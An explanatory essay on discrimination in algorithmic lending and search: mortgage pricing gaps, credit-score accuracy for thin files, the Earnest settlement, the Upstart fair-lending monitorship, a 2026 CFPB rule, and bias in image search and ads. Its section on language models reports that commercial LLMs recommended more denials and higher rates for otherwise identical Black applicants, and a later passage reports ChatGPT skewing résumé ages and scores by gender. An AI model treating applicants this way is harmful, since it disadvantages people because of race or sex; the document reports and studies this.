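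Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are companies under government control that buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee investors against default. In return they charge a fee, which depends mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan compared with the value of the home. Two borrowers with the same values therefore cost the lender the same for default risk. If one of them pays a higher interest rate, the lender cannot easily justify it by saying that this borrower is riskier, because somebody else has taken on the risk at a known price. (The lender does keep a little of it. Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac can return a loan that broke the rules.)

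In the 2019 working paper with the same title, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues estimated that Latino and Black borrowers paid 7.9 basis points more on loans to buy a home and 3.6 more on refinancing. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so on a $200,000 loan these gaps cost about $158 and $72 in the first year. The 2022 version estimates that minority borrowers paid more than $450 million extra a year on loans backed by Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the Federal Housing Administration, which insures lenders against default. The gaps were especially large in neighbourhoods with many minority residents.

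By about 2018, 45% of the largest mortgage lenders offered loans online or through an app, according to *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Bartlett and colleagues found similar racial gaps at online and traditional lenders on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but smaller gaps at online lenders on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. Software can charge some people more even if no staff member is prejudiced, for example if it learns which customers are unlikely to compare offers.

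The main reply is that the interest rate is only part of the price. Borrowers can pay an upfront fee, called "points", to get a lower rate. Someone short of cash may prefer a higher rate with no fee, and comparing only rates will make that person seem overcharged. Federal Reserve economists found that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid rates 2 to 3 basis points higher than white borrowers but also paid fewer points, which offset the difference, as Hollier (2020) reports in *Economists Say Mortgage Discrimination is Overblown*.

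In the 2018–2019 records, Bhutta and colleagues found unexplained interest rate gaps of 1 basis point for Black borrowers and 2 for Hispanic borrowers. These groups also paid slightly higher upfront origination fees, by about $40 and $80 respectively on a $200,000 loan. Because their fees and rates were both higher, a preference for lower fees does not explain the rate gaps. The evidence for price discrimination is therefore decent, though the amount per borrower is probably well below the first estimates.

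### When the score is less accurate for one group

All these comparisons treat a credit score as equally informative for everyone. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, tested that assumption using credit records for 50 million people, with race inferred from names and addresses. They found that scores were worse at distinguishing minority applicants who would default from those who would not.

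The problem comes largely from thin credit files, which contain few accounts or only a few years of history. A common measure of a score's accuracy is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repaid above a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Accuracy was 0.85 for people with 10 to 14 accounts but only 0.72 for people with one or two, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two.

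An invented example shows how this can keep people from getting loans. Two groups each have 100 applicants. In each group, 40 people are safe, with a 2% chance of default, and 60 are risky, with a 12% chance. The lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of default is below 5%.

In the group with thick files, the score classifies 90% of people correctly. It rates 42 people as good, of whom 36 are safe and 6 are risky. Their average risk is 3.4%, so the lender approves them all. In the group with thin files, the score classifies 70% correctly. It rates 46 people as good, of whom 28 are safe and 18 are risky. Their average risk is 5.9%, so the lender refuses them all, including the safe borrowers.

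The groups are equally risky, and the lender uses the same cut-off for both. It doesn't need to know anyone's race, because it can see which files are thin. A real score has many values, so the effect would be more gradual. The effect can also reverse. With a cut-off of 10%, the lender would approve all 100 people with thin files and only 42 with thick ones. Inaccuracy hurts a group when its typical applicant falls short of the cut-off and people have to look safer than average to get a loan.

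Refused applicants have no mortgage repayment data, so Blattner and Nelson checked how these people later handled other debts, such as car loans and credit cards. They then tried to reduce the gap in the score's accuracy between groups. Training a separate model for each group hardly helped, and neither did giving minority applicants more weight in the training data. Differences in what people's credit files contained explained about half of the gap. A better algorithm is therefore unlikely to solve the problem without better information, such as records of more kinds of payment.

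Blattner and Nelson built a model of the mortgage market, using mainly refinancing loans. In the model, making scores as accurate for minority applicants as for others raised the minority approval rate by 8 percentage points and closed about half of the approval gap. Nearly half of this gain came from people whom a fully informed lender would have approved. The size of the gain depends on the model's assumptions, but less accurate scores can lower minority approval rates even if lenders do not discriminate. Minority and other borrowers who were barely approved defaulted at similar rates, 6.9% and 6.3%. If lenders had been holding minority applicants to a higher standard, the minority borrowers who were barely approved should have defaulted less often than the others.

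This finding also limits what Bhutta and colleagues can conclude. They control for credit score, so when a lender refuses a safe borrower because of a thin credit file, the refusal counts as explained. They say this kind of harm is outside the scope of their study.

### Past inequality in the credit record

A credit score can also be lower because it accurately records more missed payments. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit files to census and tax records for more than 25 million people. In 2020 the average score was 719 for white people and 621 for Black people. By age 30, 73% of Black people had fallen at least 90 days behind on a payment in the previous four years, compared with 36% of white people. The most common cause was an unpaid household bill, such as a phone or electricity bill.

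On average, the score understated the risk for Black people, at least for debts and bills in general. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people and 47% of white people fell seriously behind in the next four years. This is compatible with Blattner and Nelson's findings, because a score can understate a group's average risk and still misjudge many of its safe borrowers. Their simulations show that inaccuracy alone can produce a pattern like this when the groups' underlying risks differ.

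VantageScore, the company behind the score, had earlier used postcodes to estimate race and reported no racial bias. Bakker and colleagues repeated its analysis and found that the postcode method was the main reason its result differed from theirs. How a company determines people's race can therefore affect whether its score appears fair.

The reasons for the difference in missed payments are less clear. Income explained only about 15% of the gap between Black and white people, and income and wealth together explained at most about a third. The parents' credit scores alone explained roughly a third. Bakker and colleagues studied families who moved and estimated that at least half of the differences between home towns came from growing up there. They have some evidence that the same influences affect the racial gap, but they describe the possible mechanisms as suggestive.

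Stricter enforcement of the ban on disparate treatment would do little to narrow a gap that comes from accurate records of missed payments. The causes of such a gap lie mostly outside the lender and often begin before the applicant is old enough to borrow.

### Language models as underwriters

A paired test avoids the problem of missing controls. Bowen, Price and colleagues ran one in 2024 on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They took real applications from federal mortgage records, varied the race and credit score, and asked leading commercial models whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

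*AI exhibits racial bias in mortgage underwriting decisions, researchers find* (2024) reports that large language models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. The gaps appeared in several generations of models from three companies. They were largest for applicants with low credit scores and for riskier loans, according to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*. When the researchers told the models to make unbiased decisions, the approval gap disappeared and the interest rate gap shrank significantly.

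Race itself very likely caused the difference, which none of the studies of real lenders can establish so directly. As with other outside audits, the harm to real people is less clear, because a lender has no lawful reason to tell its software an applicant's race. Telling a model to ignore race is also only a partial repair, because a model that does so may still respond to a name or a postcode, and an instruction that works on one model may fail on its successor. Newer models have replaced those of 2024, so a lender would have to repeat the test on the model it plans to use, using its own instructions and leaving in the names and addresses.

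## Finding which input lowers a group's scores: student loan underwriting

Comparing refusal rates can reveal a gap between groups, but finding the input that causes it requires examining the scoring model. The Massachusetts Attorney General examined the model used by Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances student loans. She alleged that one input, the default rate among borrowers from the applicant's college, had penalised Black and Hispanic applicants. In July 2025 Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and change its practices. It denied the allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

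### Three stages and one troublesome input

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's settlement, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes three stages of Earnest's underwriting. The first two, "prescreen decline" and "quick decline", included fixed rules that rejected anyone who lacked a required characteristic. The third produced a "risk score". Earnest's models recommended whether to approve a loan and at what interest rate, and applicants with higher scores got better rates.

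Until 30 June 2023, one of Earnest's fixed rules was to automatically refuse anyone who was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident with a green card. It applied this rule at the first stage, before considering whether the person could repay. The Attorney General alleged that this risked disadvantaging people because of their national origin, another trait the law protects. Such a rule is easy to find because a single fact decides the outcome. But a company that never lends to a group has no record of how its members repay, which makes the rule harder to defend with evidence.

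The inputs to a score are harder to judge because each only partly determines the result. Earnest began refinancing student loans in 2015 with a scorecard, a list of characteristics that each add points to a total. People chose the scorecard's inputs and weights by hand, based on what they thought would predict default, although the Massachusetts Attorney General's press release, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), refers to artificial intelligence.

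Until 13 September 2017 the scorecard included the Cohort Default Rate, a federal statistic on the average rate of loan defaults at each college. An applicant could lose points because other people from the same college had failed to repay. Black and Hispanic students are more likely to attend colleges with high default rates. According to Democratic senators' staff in the U.S. Senate's *Use of Educational Data to Make Credit Determinations*, the CFPB warned in 2012 that lenders who used the rate might charge these students more than equally creditworthy white students at other colleges.

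An invented scorecard shows how an analyst can find the input responsible. Suppose the average applicant in each group gets these points:

| Part of the score | White applicants | Black applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and debts | 30 | 28 | 2 |
| Credit history | 34 | 30 | 4 |
| College's default rate | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 80 | 68 | 12 |

The college's default rate produces half the gap. Suppose a Black applicant's finances earn 64 points, the same as the average white applicant's, but her college earns only 6, for a total of 70. If the cut-off is 72, the lender refuses her, although it would have approved her if her college had earned as many points as the average white applicant's.

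This arithmetic finds the source of a gap but doesn't show that the input is unjustified. Credit history also widens the gap in the example, and lenders defend it because it predicts repayment. A test of the college's default rate should measure how much it improves predictions once the lender knows the applicant's own income and credit history. If it hardly improves them, the lender is penalising students for very little gain. The settlement contains no such test, and doesn't give the size of the racial gap in approvals or interest rates. The Attorney General alleged that Earnest had no firm procedure for deciding whether an input predicted repayment, and had not tested how its inputs affected different groups.

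Earnest had reason to be careful about using college data when it launched its refinancing product in 2015. In 2007 New York's attorney general had called the use of such data "educational redlining", after the old practice of refusing to lend in minority neighbourhoods. In 2014 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation brought a case against Sallie Mae Bank and Navient Solutions after finding that their use of the Cohort Default Rate in pricing student loans broke the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

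Dropping the rate did not make approvals equal across colleges. Earnest gave the senators figures for April 2019 to January 2020, more than a year after the change. It had approved 64.2% of refinancing applicants from colleges with many minority students and 73.5% of the others. It had approved 48.0% of applicants from community colleges and 73.9% of the others. Earnest attributed these differences to applicants' incomes and individual credit profiles. By then, it wrote, the only educational input in the model was the type of degree, which it weighted by historical unemployment rates. Because the figures group applicants by college rather than by race, and there are none from before September 2017 for comparison, they don't show whether the change narrowed the racial gap.

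### Staff decisions and a model that copied them

Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or committee to approve any departure from a model's recommendation, but the Attorney General alleged that until 2018 underwriters could in practice override approvals and prices. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no instructions on how to weigh them. An underwriter might offer a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm, even if the score called for a higher rate. Applicants in similar financial circumstances sometimes got different results.

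These allegations mainly concern arbitrary decisions. The state did not publish evidence that the overrides favoured white applicants, though such discretion makes unequal treatment easier to practise and harder to detect. In internal messages, underwriters discussed their own biases and worried that colleagues were misapplying adjustments.

In 2019 Earnest began making new student loans as well as refinancing old ones. The Attorney General alleged that it designed the model for the new loans, at least in part, to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. If so, the problem was a badly chosen label rather than a badly chosen input. The model was trained to predict whom the company would have approved, not who would repay. Copying past decisions also makes problems harder to remove. If some of those decisions relied on the college default rate, the model could reproduce part of the rate's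 effect through related inputs, such as a college's rank, even if the rate itself was not an input.

Testing might have caught this, but the state alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact and never checked individual files for unequal treatment by staff, which is called transactional testing. Earnest had told the senators in March 2020 that its compliance team used transactional testing to look for discrimination. Perhaps the two sides meant different periods or different kinds of check, but the published documents don't resolve the contradiction. Earnest also required written certification that each new underwriting criterion complied with its fair lending policy, but according to the state, its compliance officer never received any such certification.

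### Wrong reasons for refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. These reasons let applicants correct mistakes, and they can reveal an input that nobody outside the company knew about.

At Earnest, employees who refused an application chose up to three reasons from a menu. Some versions of the menu left out educational inputs that affected the score, such as the college's default rate or rank. The Attorney General alleged that employees picked another reason when the true one was missing. Earnest later used a model to generate reasons automatically. When that model produced none, an employee had to work out why the scoring model had refused the applicant, but could not see how the scoring model had reached its decision.

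A student whose college lowered her score might therefore have received a letter that gave a different reason. She could have spent months fixing the wrong problem, and she would have had no reason to complain about the use of college data. Few applicants can report a discriminatory input if the lender's letters never mention it, so a shortage of complaints is weak evidence that a model is fair.

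### What Earnest agreed to change

Earnest must not use the Cohort Default Rate or a college's rank in any model, and must end the green-card rule. It must test its models and fixed rules every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from staff. For each application, it must keep the inputs, prediction, decision, any price offered and, for loans it made, the repayment history. It must also use interpretable models and check that the reasons in refusal letters are accurate.

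These records would let an investigator rerun past decisions with an input removed. But the settlement doesn't define how large a gap counts as failure, or require Earnest to look for a model with a smaller gap. Earnest sends its compliance reports to the Attorney General and doesn't have to publish them.

### One applicant, different colleges: the Upstart test

The dispute over Upstart, whose scoring model banks use to make personal loans, produced far more technical detail. The model uses more than 1,500 variables, including education. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, tested it from outside. KPBS (2020) reports that the group applied online for dozens of loans as an invented 24-year-old man, a financial analyst in New York earning $50,000 a year. It kept many other details constant and changed only the college he had attended.

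*Educational Redlining* (Student Borrower Protection Center, 2020) reports that Upstart would have charged the applicant nearly $3,499 more over a five-year loan if he had graduated from Howard University, a historically Black university, than if he had graduated from New York University. It also reports that about 90% of Howard's students were Black, compared with 6% at New York University.

The test is good evidence that the college affected the price, because nothing else changed. It is weaker evidence about Black borrowers in general, because it used only one invented applicant and varied the college, not the applicant's race. It also can't show whether the extra charge reflected a real difference in repayment.

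Upstart told the senators that the study was "inaccurate and misleading". It said its model had raised Black applicants' approval rate by 28% in 2018, with interest rates 17% lower, compared with a traditional model it had built to the CFPB's specifications. In the U.S. Senate review, the senators replied that Upstart had not disputed the Howard price difference, and that the right comparison was between minority applicants and similar white ones.

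Both sides could be right, because they are making different comparisons. Suppose a traditional model approves 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants. If a new model raises both rates by 28%, they become 64% and 44.8%. More Black applicants get loans, but their approval rate is still 70% of the white rate. Something similar seems to have happened at Upstart, which reported increases of 23% to 29% for every group it tested. If that range includes white applicants, the ratio of Black to white approval rates improved by at most about 5%.

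At the time of the test, Upstart put colleges into eight groups by the average admission-test score of their incoming students. It later switched to grouping them by graduates' average income, and adjusted for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to the same racial group. Suppose graduates of such colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000. If graduates of one of the 80% colleges earn $44,000, that is 10% above the average for such colleges, so the model treats it like one of the other colleges whose graduates earn $55,000. This should help Howard graduates, but it doesn't help Black graduates of a college with a more mixed student body where graduates' average income is low.

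### Looking for proxies among the inputs

Upstart, the Student Borrower Protection Center and the civil rights organisation NAACP Legal Defense Fund appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor in December 2020. The firm had access to Upstart's data and model.

The monitor looked for close proxies, which it defines as inputs that predict repayment solely or largely because of their link to a protected trait. Using a close proxy would usually count as disparate treatment. An input linked to race that also helps predict repayment for other reasons is not a close proxy, but it can still cause a disparate impact. A college's default rate could easily be such an input.

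Relman Colfax, the monitor, concluded in its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), that no single input was likely to be a close proxy for race, national origin or sex. Some inputs were good at predicting whether a borrower was 62 or older, but their value to the model did not come mainly from predicting age. Upstart still agreed to limit how precisely such inputs could distinguish older people. For instance, a lender can treat every account older than ten years as exactly ten years old.

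The monitor could not check the combinations of inputs that a machine-learning model creates, so its result doesn't rule out proxies altogether.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A model without close proxies may still approve one group less often. The next step is to check whether another model would work as well with a smaller approval gap. The third report of Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes this search.

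1. **Measure the gap.** The monitor divided each group's approval rate by the comparison group's. Suppose a lender approves 400 of 1,000 white applicants and 340 of 1,000 Black applicants. The ratio is 34% divided by 40%, or 0.85. That would pass the four-fifths rule, but the monitor used a stricter limit of 0.90. It also required that the gap be too large to blame on chance, as this one is.

2. **Leave out the controls.** Unlike the regressions used to study credit cards and mortgages, this comparison did not adjust for credit history or income, because even a legitimate input may be replaceable by one with a smaller effect on the group.

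3. **Ask what the model is for.** Upstart's model predicts default and early repayment, both of which affect what a lender earns. The monitor assumed that this was a legitimate business need.

4. **Build alternatives.** A computer tried many combinations of inputs, leaving some out each time, and adjusted the settings that control how the model learns. It then retrained the model and measured its accuracy and the approval gap.

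5. **Discard the bad ones.** The monitor would not recommend a model that was meaningfully less accurate, created a significant new gap for another group, or worsened a significant gap that already existed. It would also reject one that became meaningfully worse at predicting risk for another group.

Upstart's ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in 2021 and early 2022. The monitor stressed that this did not prove a violation and that it often finds such gaps in other lenders' models. Upstart called the disparity "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities, including credit scores", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

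The search produced two notable alternatives. The monitor measured accuracy with Upstart's own error score, which uses a confidential formula to combine errors in predicting default and early repayment. A lower score means greater accuracy.

| Compared with the current model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra error, in points | 4.8 | 15.3 |
| Ratio of approval rates for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at 0.90 or above |
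| Loans that customers accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |
| Monitor's opinion | Would probably have recommended it | Would not recommend it |

The exact ratios are also confidential. In the invented example, a model like Model 2 might approve 410 white and 361 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.88. A model like Model 4 might approve 420 and 382, a ratio of 0.91. In both cases, more people in each group get loans.

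Upstart had updated its model by the time the analysis was finished, so the monitor recommended the method for future versions instead of asking the company to adopt Model 2.

### How much accuracy should a lender give up?

Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, including the 0.90 limit. It rejected the monitor's test for whether an alternative is accurate enough, and the two sides ended the monitorship in March 2024 without agreeing.

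A model's accuracy varies from one set of borrowers to another, and the monitor based its argument on this variation. Upstart divides its borrowers into equal portions, trains the model on all but one and tests it on the one left out. It repeats this for each portion and averages the errors. Using five portions, the monitor calculated that the average was uncertain by about 10 points in either direction. It reasoned that by using the model, Upstart had accepted any performance within that range. Model 2's extra 4.8 points fell within the range, but Model 4's extra 15.3 points did not.

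Upstart looks at the difference between the two models' errors on each portion. Suppose the current model has errors of 480, 500 and 520 on three portions, and the alternative has 485, 505 and 525. The averages are 500 and 505, and the uncertainty in the first average is about 12 points, so the monitor would treat the models as comparable. Upstart would point out that the alternative was 5 points worse on every portion.

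Upstart has the better method for detecting a difference in accuracy. Both models make larger errors on a portion with many unpredictable borrowers, so we can learn little about which model is better from the variation between portions. Oddly, the monitor's range would also require a lender with more erratic results to accept a larger loss of accuracy. But a reliable difference can still be too small to matter. Upstart usually wants an improvement of at least one point before it updates its model, so it would struggle to argue that a smaller loss was important.

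The monitor's practical evidence is more persuasive than its statistical rule. The monitor trained a simplified version of Upstart's model, and an alternative with a smaller racial gap, on loans from before December 2018. The alternative was 8.9 points worse than the simplified model on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, and it did better on two of five portions of those later loans. The monitor acknowledged a flaw in this experiment. It had used data up to 2021 to choose which inputs to remove, so the alternative benefited indirectly from data that came after its training period.

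Model 2 was also about as good as the current model at identifying who would default. Its extra error may therefore lie mostly in predicting who would repay early. Those errors affect investors' profits but do not mean more borrowers would take on loans they can't afford.

Money is probably a better measure of the remaining difference than points on a confidential scale. Upstart earns a fee for each loan a customer accepts, so it would have gained directly from Model 2. Its partners would have borne the estimated 3.6% loss of profit, and Upstart said it depends on lenders and investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy. But the estimate assumes that the current model's predictions are exactly right. The monitor found signs that the model overpredicts default. If it does, some of the extra loans would have been more profitable than estimated.

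A lender that accepts only exactly as accurate an alternative will rarely accept any, because it built the original model to be as accurate as possible. The monitor warned that elaborate testing could then become "window-dressing". Some lenders instead set a limit in advance, such as a 5% fall in a standard measure of accuracy, and use the same limit to decide when an ageing model needs rebuilding. That seems reasonable, because the loss they accept for fairness is no larger than the one they already tolerate for convenience.

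Upstart said its own search method could substantially reduce disparities, but the monitor did not verify this. For approval gaps, Upstart planned to use this method only when the ratio fell below 0.80, and a more traditional search when it was between 0.80 and 0.90. The monitor's public reports contain no later figures showing that the gap for Black applicants closed.

### The law after July 2026

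The Attorney General of Massachusetts alleged that each use of the college default rate broke the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and therefore also the state's consumer protection law. She also alleged that each use was an unfair practice under the state law, regardless of whether it broke the federal act. A lender facing the first argument today would point to the CFPB's rule dropping disparate impact, in force since 21 July 2026.

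The CFPB's main reason for the rule is that the Act lacks the wording that supports disparate impact claims in some other anti-discrimination laws, according to WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations*. The CFPB also notes that the Supreme Court has not held that these claims are available under all anti-discrimination laws, according to the law firm Winthrop's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*. The rule follows an April 2025 executive order that directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their regulations and enforcement.

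Opponents cite the history of Regulation B, which had included an "effects test" since 1977 on the grounds that Congress intended one, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged, Husch Blackwell reports. Courts may not accept the CFPB's reading, depending largely on whether judges give more weight to the Act's wording or to how regulators and courts applied it for decades.

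Two lawsuits have brought the question to court. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations filed the first in Washington on 27 May 2026. They argue in *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026) that the rule dismantles fundamental protections in the Act. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) lists BLDS, a statistics company that worked on the Upstart monitorship, among the plaintiffs. Companies that test models for lenders stand to lose business if fewer lenders need the tests.

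The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second suit in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. Rouzer reports that their lawyers include the Legal Defense Fund, which had challenged Upstart. The first case was still under way then, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

The rule also restricts another remedy, special programmes that offer credit to disadvantaged groups. Lenders may still run them, but can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. During the monitorship, Upstart had proposed a programme that would have offered lower rates in certain neighbourhoods, but the monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to endorse it.

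The change matters more for student loans than for mortgages. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, but that Act generally doesn't cover tuition loans. The Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces the Equal Credit Opportunity Act against some lenders, has taken a step similar to the CFPB's.

State law is therefore the more promising route for a student who suspects that a lender counted her college against her. New Jersey has its own rule on disparate impact, which mortgage bankers are challenging in court, and Massachusetts can still make the second of its two arguments. Federal law also still requires lenders to give accurate reasons for refusing a loan, because that duty comes from a separate part of the Act that the CFPB's three changes do not affect.

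## Measuring how search results portray women and Black people

An analyst can check whether search results misrepresent a group by choosing queries, collecting the results and recording who appears in them and how. The totals mean little without a baseline, such as the share of women in an occupation, and people disagree about the baseline more than any other part of the method. An experiment can then test whether the results change what viewers believe.

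### Counting women in image searches

In 2013, women made up 11% of the people in Google's image results for "CEO" but 27% of American chief executives, according to the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015). The figures come from *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015), a study of 45 occupations.

Kay and colleagues chose their search queries from the occupations for which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the share of women. They dropped any that didn't make an obvious search, such as "miscellaneous media and communication workers", and any whose usual name reveals the worker's sex, such as "seamstress". They collected the top 100 Google images for each of the remaining 96 occupations.

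Three online workers then recorded whether each image showed women, men, children or nobody, and the researchers used the majority answer. The researchers excluded more than half the occupations at this stage. Searches for "dishwasher" mostly returned machines, and "baker" returned people with that surname. Pictures of hairdressers usually included a client, so it was unclear whose sex to count. The remaining 45 occupations had about the same mix of men and women as the full official list, so excluding the others probably did not distort the result much.

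The CEO figures overstate the pattern across the whole study. Women were underrepresented by even more in images of authors (25% of the images, 56% of the workforce), but they were overrepresented in images of telemarketers (64% of the images, 50% of the workforce). In nearly half the occupations, including engineers and pharmacists, the share of women in the images was within five percentage points of their share of the workforce. On average, a job with equal numbers of men and women would have about 45% women in its image results (95% confidence interval, 39% to 48%).

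Kay and colleagues also found signs that the images exaggerate the majority sex's share of an occupation, though the result fell just short of statistical significance. Such exaggeration would add to the general shortage of women in images of mostly male jobs and roughly offset it in images of mostly female jobs.

Search results can also differ in how they portray women and men, which a count doesn't measure. Online workers who rated the pictures found people of a job's majority sex more professional and competent, and people of the other sex more inappropriate. Many of the "female construction workers", for example, were models posing in skimpy costumes. The raters' own stereotypes may explain part of the difference. A more objective measure is the share of the visible body that the face takes up. Men's faces are typically more prominent, and viewers tend to rate people with prominent faces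 as more intelligent and ambitious, according to *Representativeness and face-ism*.

### What viewers take from the pictures

To test the effect on viewers, Kay and colleagues asked people what percentage of workers in a job were women. Two weeks later they showed the same people eight images for that job, with the proportion of women altered, and asked again. The second answers fitted this equation, with everything in percentages:

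$$\text{second estimate} = 7.4 + 0.80\times\text{first estimate} + 0.07\times\text{women in the images}$$

Someone who first estimated 30% would be expected to estimate about 31% after seeing only men and 38% after seeing only women. Raising the share of women in the CEO results from 11% to 27% would raise the estimate by about one point. The effect is real but small, and the experiment measured it immediately after people saw the images. It might build up over years of searching or fade by the next day. People's first estimates tracked the official figures closely, which is some reason to doubt that years of skewed pictures had badly misled them.

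Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues repeated the count on a much larger scale in *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024). They searched Google for 3,495 categories of people, from "physicist" to "neighbour", and had more than 6,000 people code the gender of the faces in the top 100 images for each. The average gap between the images and the US workforce was again modest. On a scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), the average across 685 occupations was 0.15 in the images and 0.08 in the workforce, or 57.5% and 54% men.

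They compared the images with text by measuring how closely news articles associate each category with words such as "she" and "he". The average was 0.03 for text and 0.14 for images. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because one measures associations between words and the other counts faces. But images were still more skewed under several ways of putting the two on the same scale. One likely reason is that a photograph of a doctor usually shows the doctor's sex, which a sentence can leave out.

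In their experiment, 423 Americans googled pictures of jobs, news text about jobs, or unrelated things such as apples. They then rated how strongly they associated each job with men or women. Ratings in the picture group were 0.06 further from neutral than in either of the other groups, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Reading text made no measurable difference. The participants ran live searches, which makes the test more realistic than Kay's, but they also chose which picture to use.

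The same problem affects the follow-up by Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*. In nearly 1.4 million images and videos from several platforms, women looked younger than men, although US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men. The census figures don't give age by sex for each occupation, so the comparison uses broad industries. Participants who picked a photograph of a woman for a job guessed an average worker age 5.5 years lower than participants who picked a man did. But people who saw no pictures of workers also gave lower ages for jobs they thought of as women's. Allowing for this difference, the pictures widened the gap by about 0.8 years.

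In June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues also ran a paired test in which ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) wrote 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, with only the applicant's name changed. Applicants with women's names were on average 1.6 years younger than those with men's names and had almost a year less experience. When ChatGPT scored the résumés out of 100, older men got the highest scores, though young women scored higher than young men. Each year of age added 0.04 points more to men's scores than to women's, or less than one point over 20 years. An employer who ranked applicants by these scores would still be letting a stereotype influence who gets an interview.

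### Arrest adverts beside people's names

Race is harder to study by counting faces, and one of the most influential tests used names instead. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, found that searching for her own name brought up an advert that read "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sells public records but had no arrest record for her.

*Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013) used first names that, according to earlier research, parents gave mostly to Black babies or mostly to white babies. Sweeney found 2,184 full names of real people online with these first names. Where there was a photograph, it showed a Black person for 88% of the names given mostly to Black babies and a white person for 96% of those given mostly to white babies. She searched for every name on Google and on the Reuters news site, where Google supplied the adverts,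 and cleared the browser's stored data each time so that earlier searches would not affect the results.

| | Names given mostly to Black babies | Names given mostly to white babies |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Instant Checkmate adverts suggesting an arrest, Reuters | 60% | 48% |
| The same share, Google | 92% | 80% |
| Adverts suggesting an arrest per 100 names searched, Reuters | 35 | 23 |
| The same rate, Google | 40 | 4 |

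Sweeney emphasised the percentages in the first two rows, which describe the wording of the adverts that appeared. The last two rows divide her counts by the number of names searched. They matter more to a job applicant, who wants to know how likely such an advert is to appear at all. On Google the difference is enormous, because Instant Checkmate's adverts rarely appeared beside the white names. (Sweeney deliberately gathered extra people for five white names that brought up almost no such adverts there. Without those five, the 4 becomes about 5.)

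Her statistical tests probably overstate the certainty a little, because they treat every advert as independent when results clustered by first name. On Reuters, 81% of the company's adverts for people called Dustin suggested an arrest, compared with 25% for people called Imani. With only 62 first names, a few unusual ones can affect the total. But the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because it appeared on both sites and, on Reuters, among professionals as well as social media users.

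The cause is much less certain. Instant Checkmate may have supplied arrest adverts more often for Black names. The company denied this and told Sweeney that it assigned the text by groups of last names, not first names. Google's system may also have learned the pattern from the public's clicks. An advertiser can supply several texts for the same search. Google shows them equally often at first, then favours the one that gets more clicks. If 3% of people who search for a Black name click on the arrest text and 2% click on the neutral one, Google will show the arrest text more and more often, even if nobody at either company intended it. Sweeney also wondered whether Google's method of storing adverts for quick delivery played a part.

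She could not distinguish between these explanations because she lacked access to the advertiser's original instructions and Google's click records, which might have settled the matter. Her test also concerns what an advert implies about the person named in a search, not who receives adverts for jobs or homes.

### Searches for "black girls"

In 2011 Safiya Noble, then a doctoral student, googled "black girls" to find activities for her stepdaughter and the girl's cousins, and got a page of pornography. Her book about search engines, *Algorithms of Oppression* (Noble, 2018), grew out of such searches. According to the publisher's description, the results for "white girls" were radically different.

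Noble criticises a 2013 United Nations campaign for implying that search results reflect the web and the people who use it, a common defence of search engines. The campaign's posters presented Google's suggested endings for phrases such as "women should", which included "stay at home" and "be slaves", as evidence of public attitudes. Noble thinks this understates Google's responsibility. A search engine ranks pages, sells advertising and responds to clicks, all of which can push some material to the top.

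She also argues that a small group has little influence over results that follow the majority. If 90 of every 100 people who search for "black girls" want pornography and 10 want something suitable for their daughters, ranking by clicks would fill the whole first page with pornography. Those results would accurately reflect what most searchers wanted but would be useless to the girls they supposedly describe.

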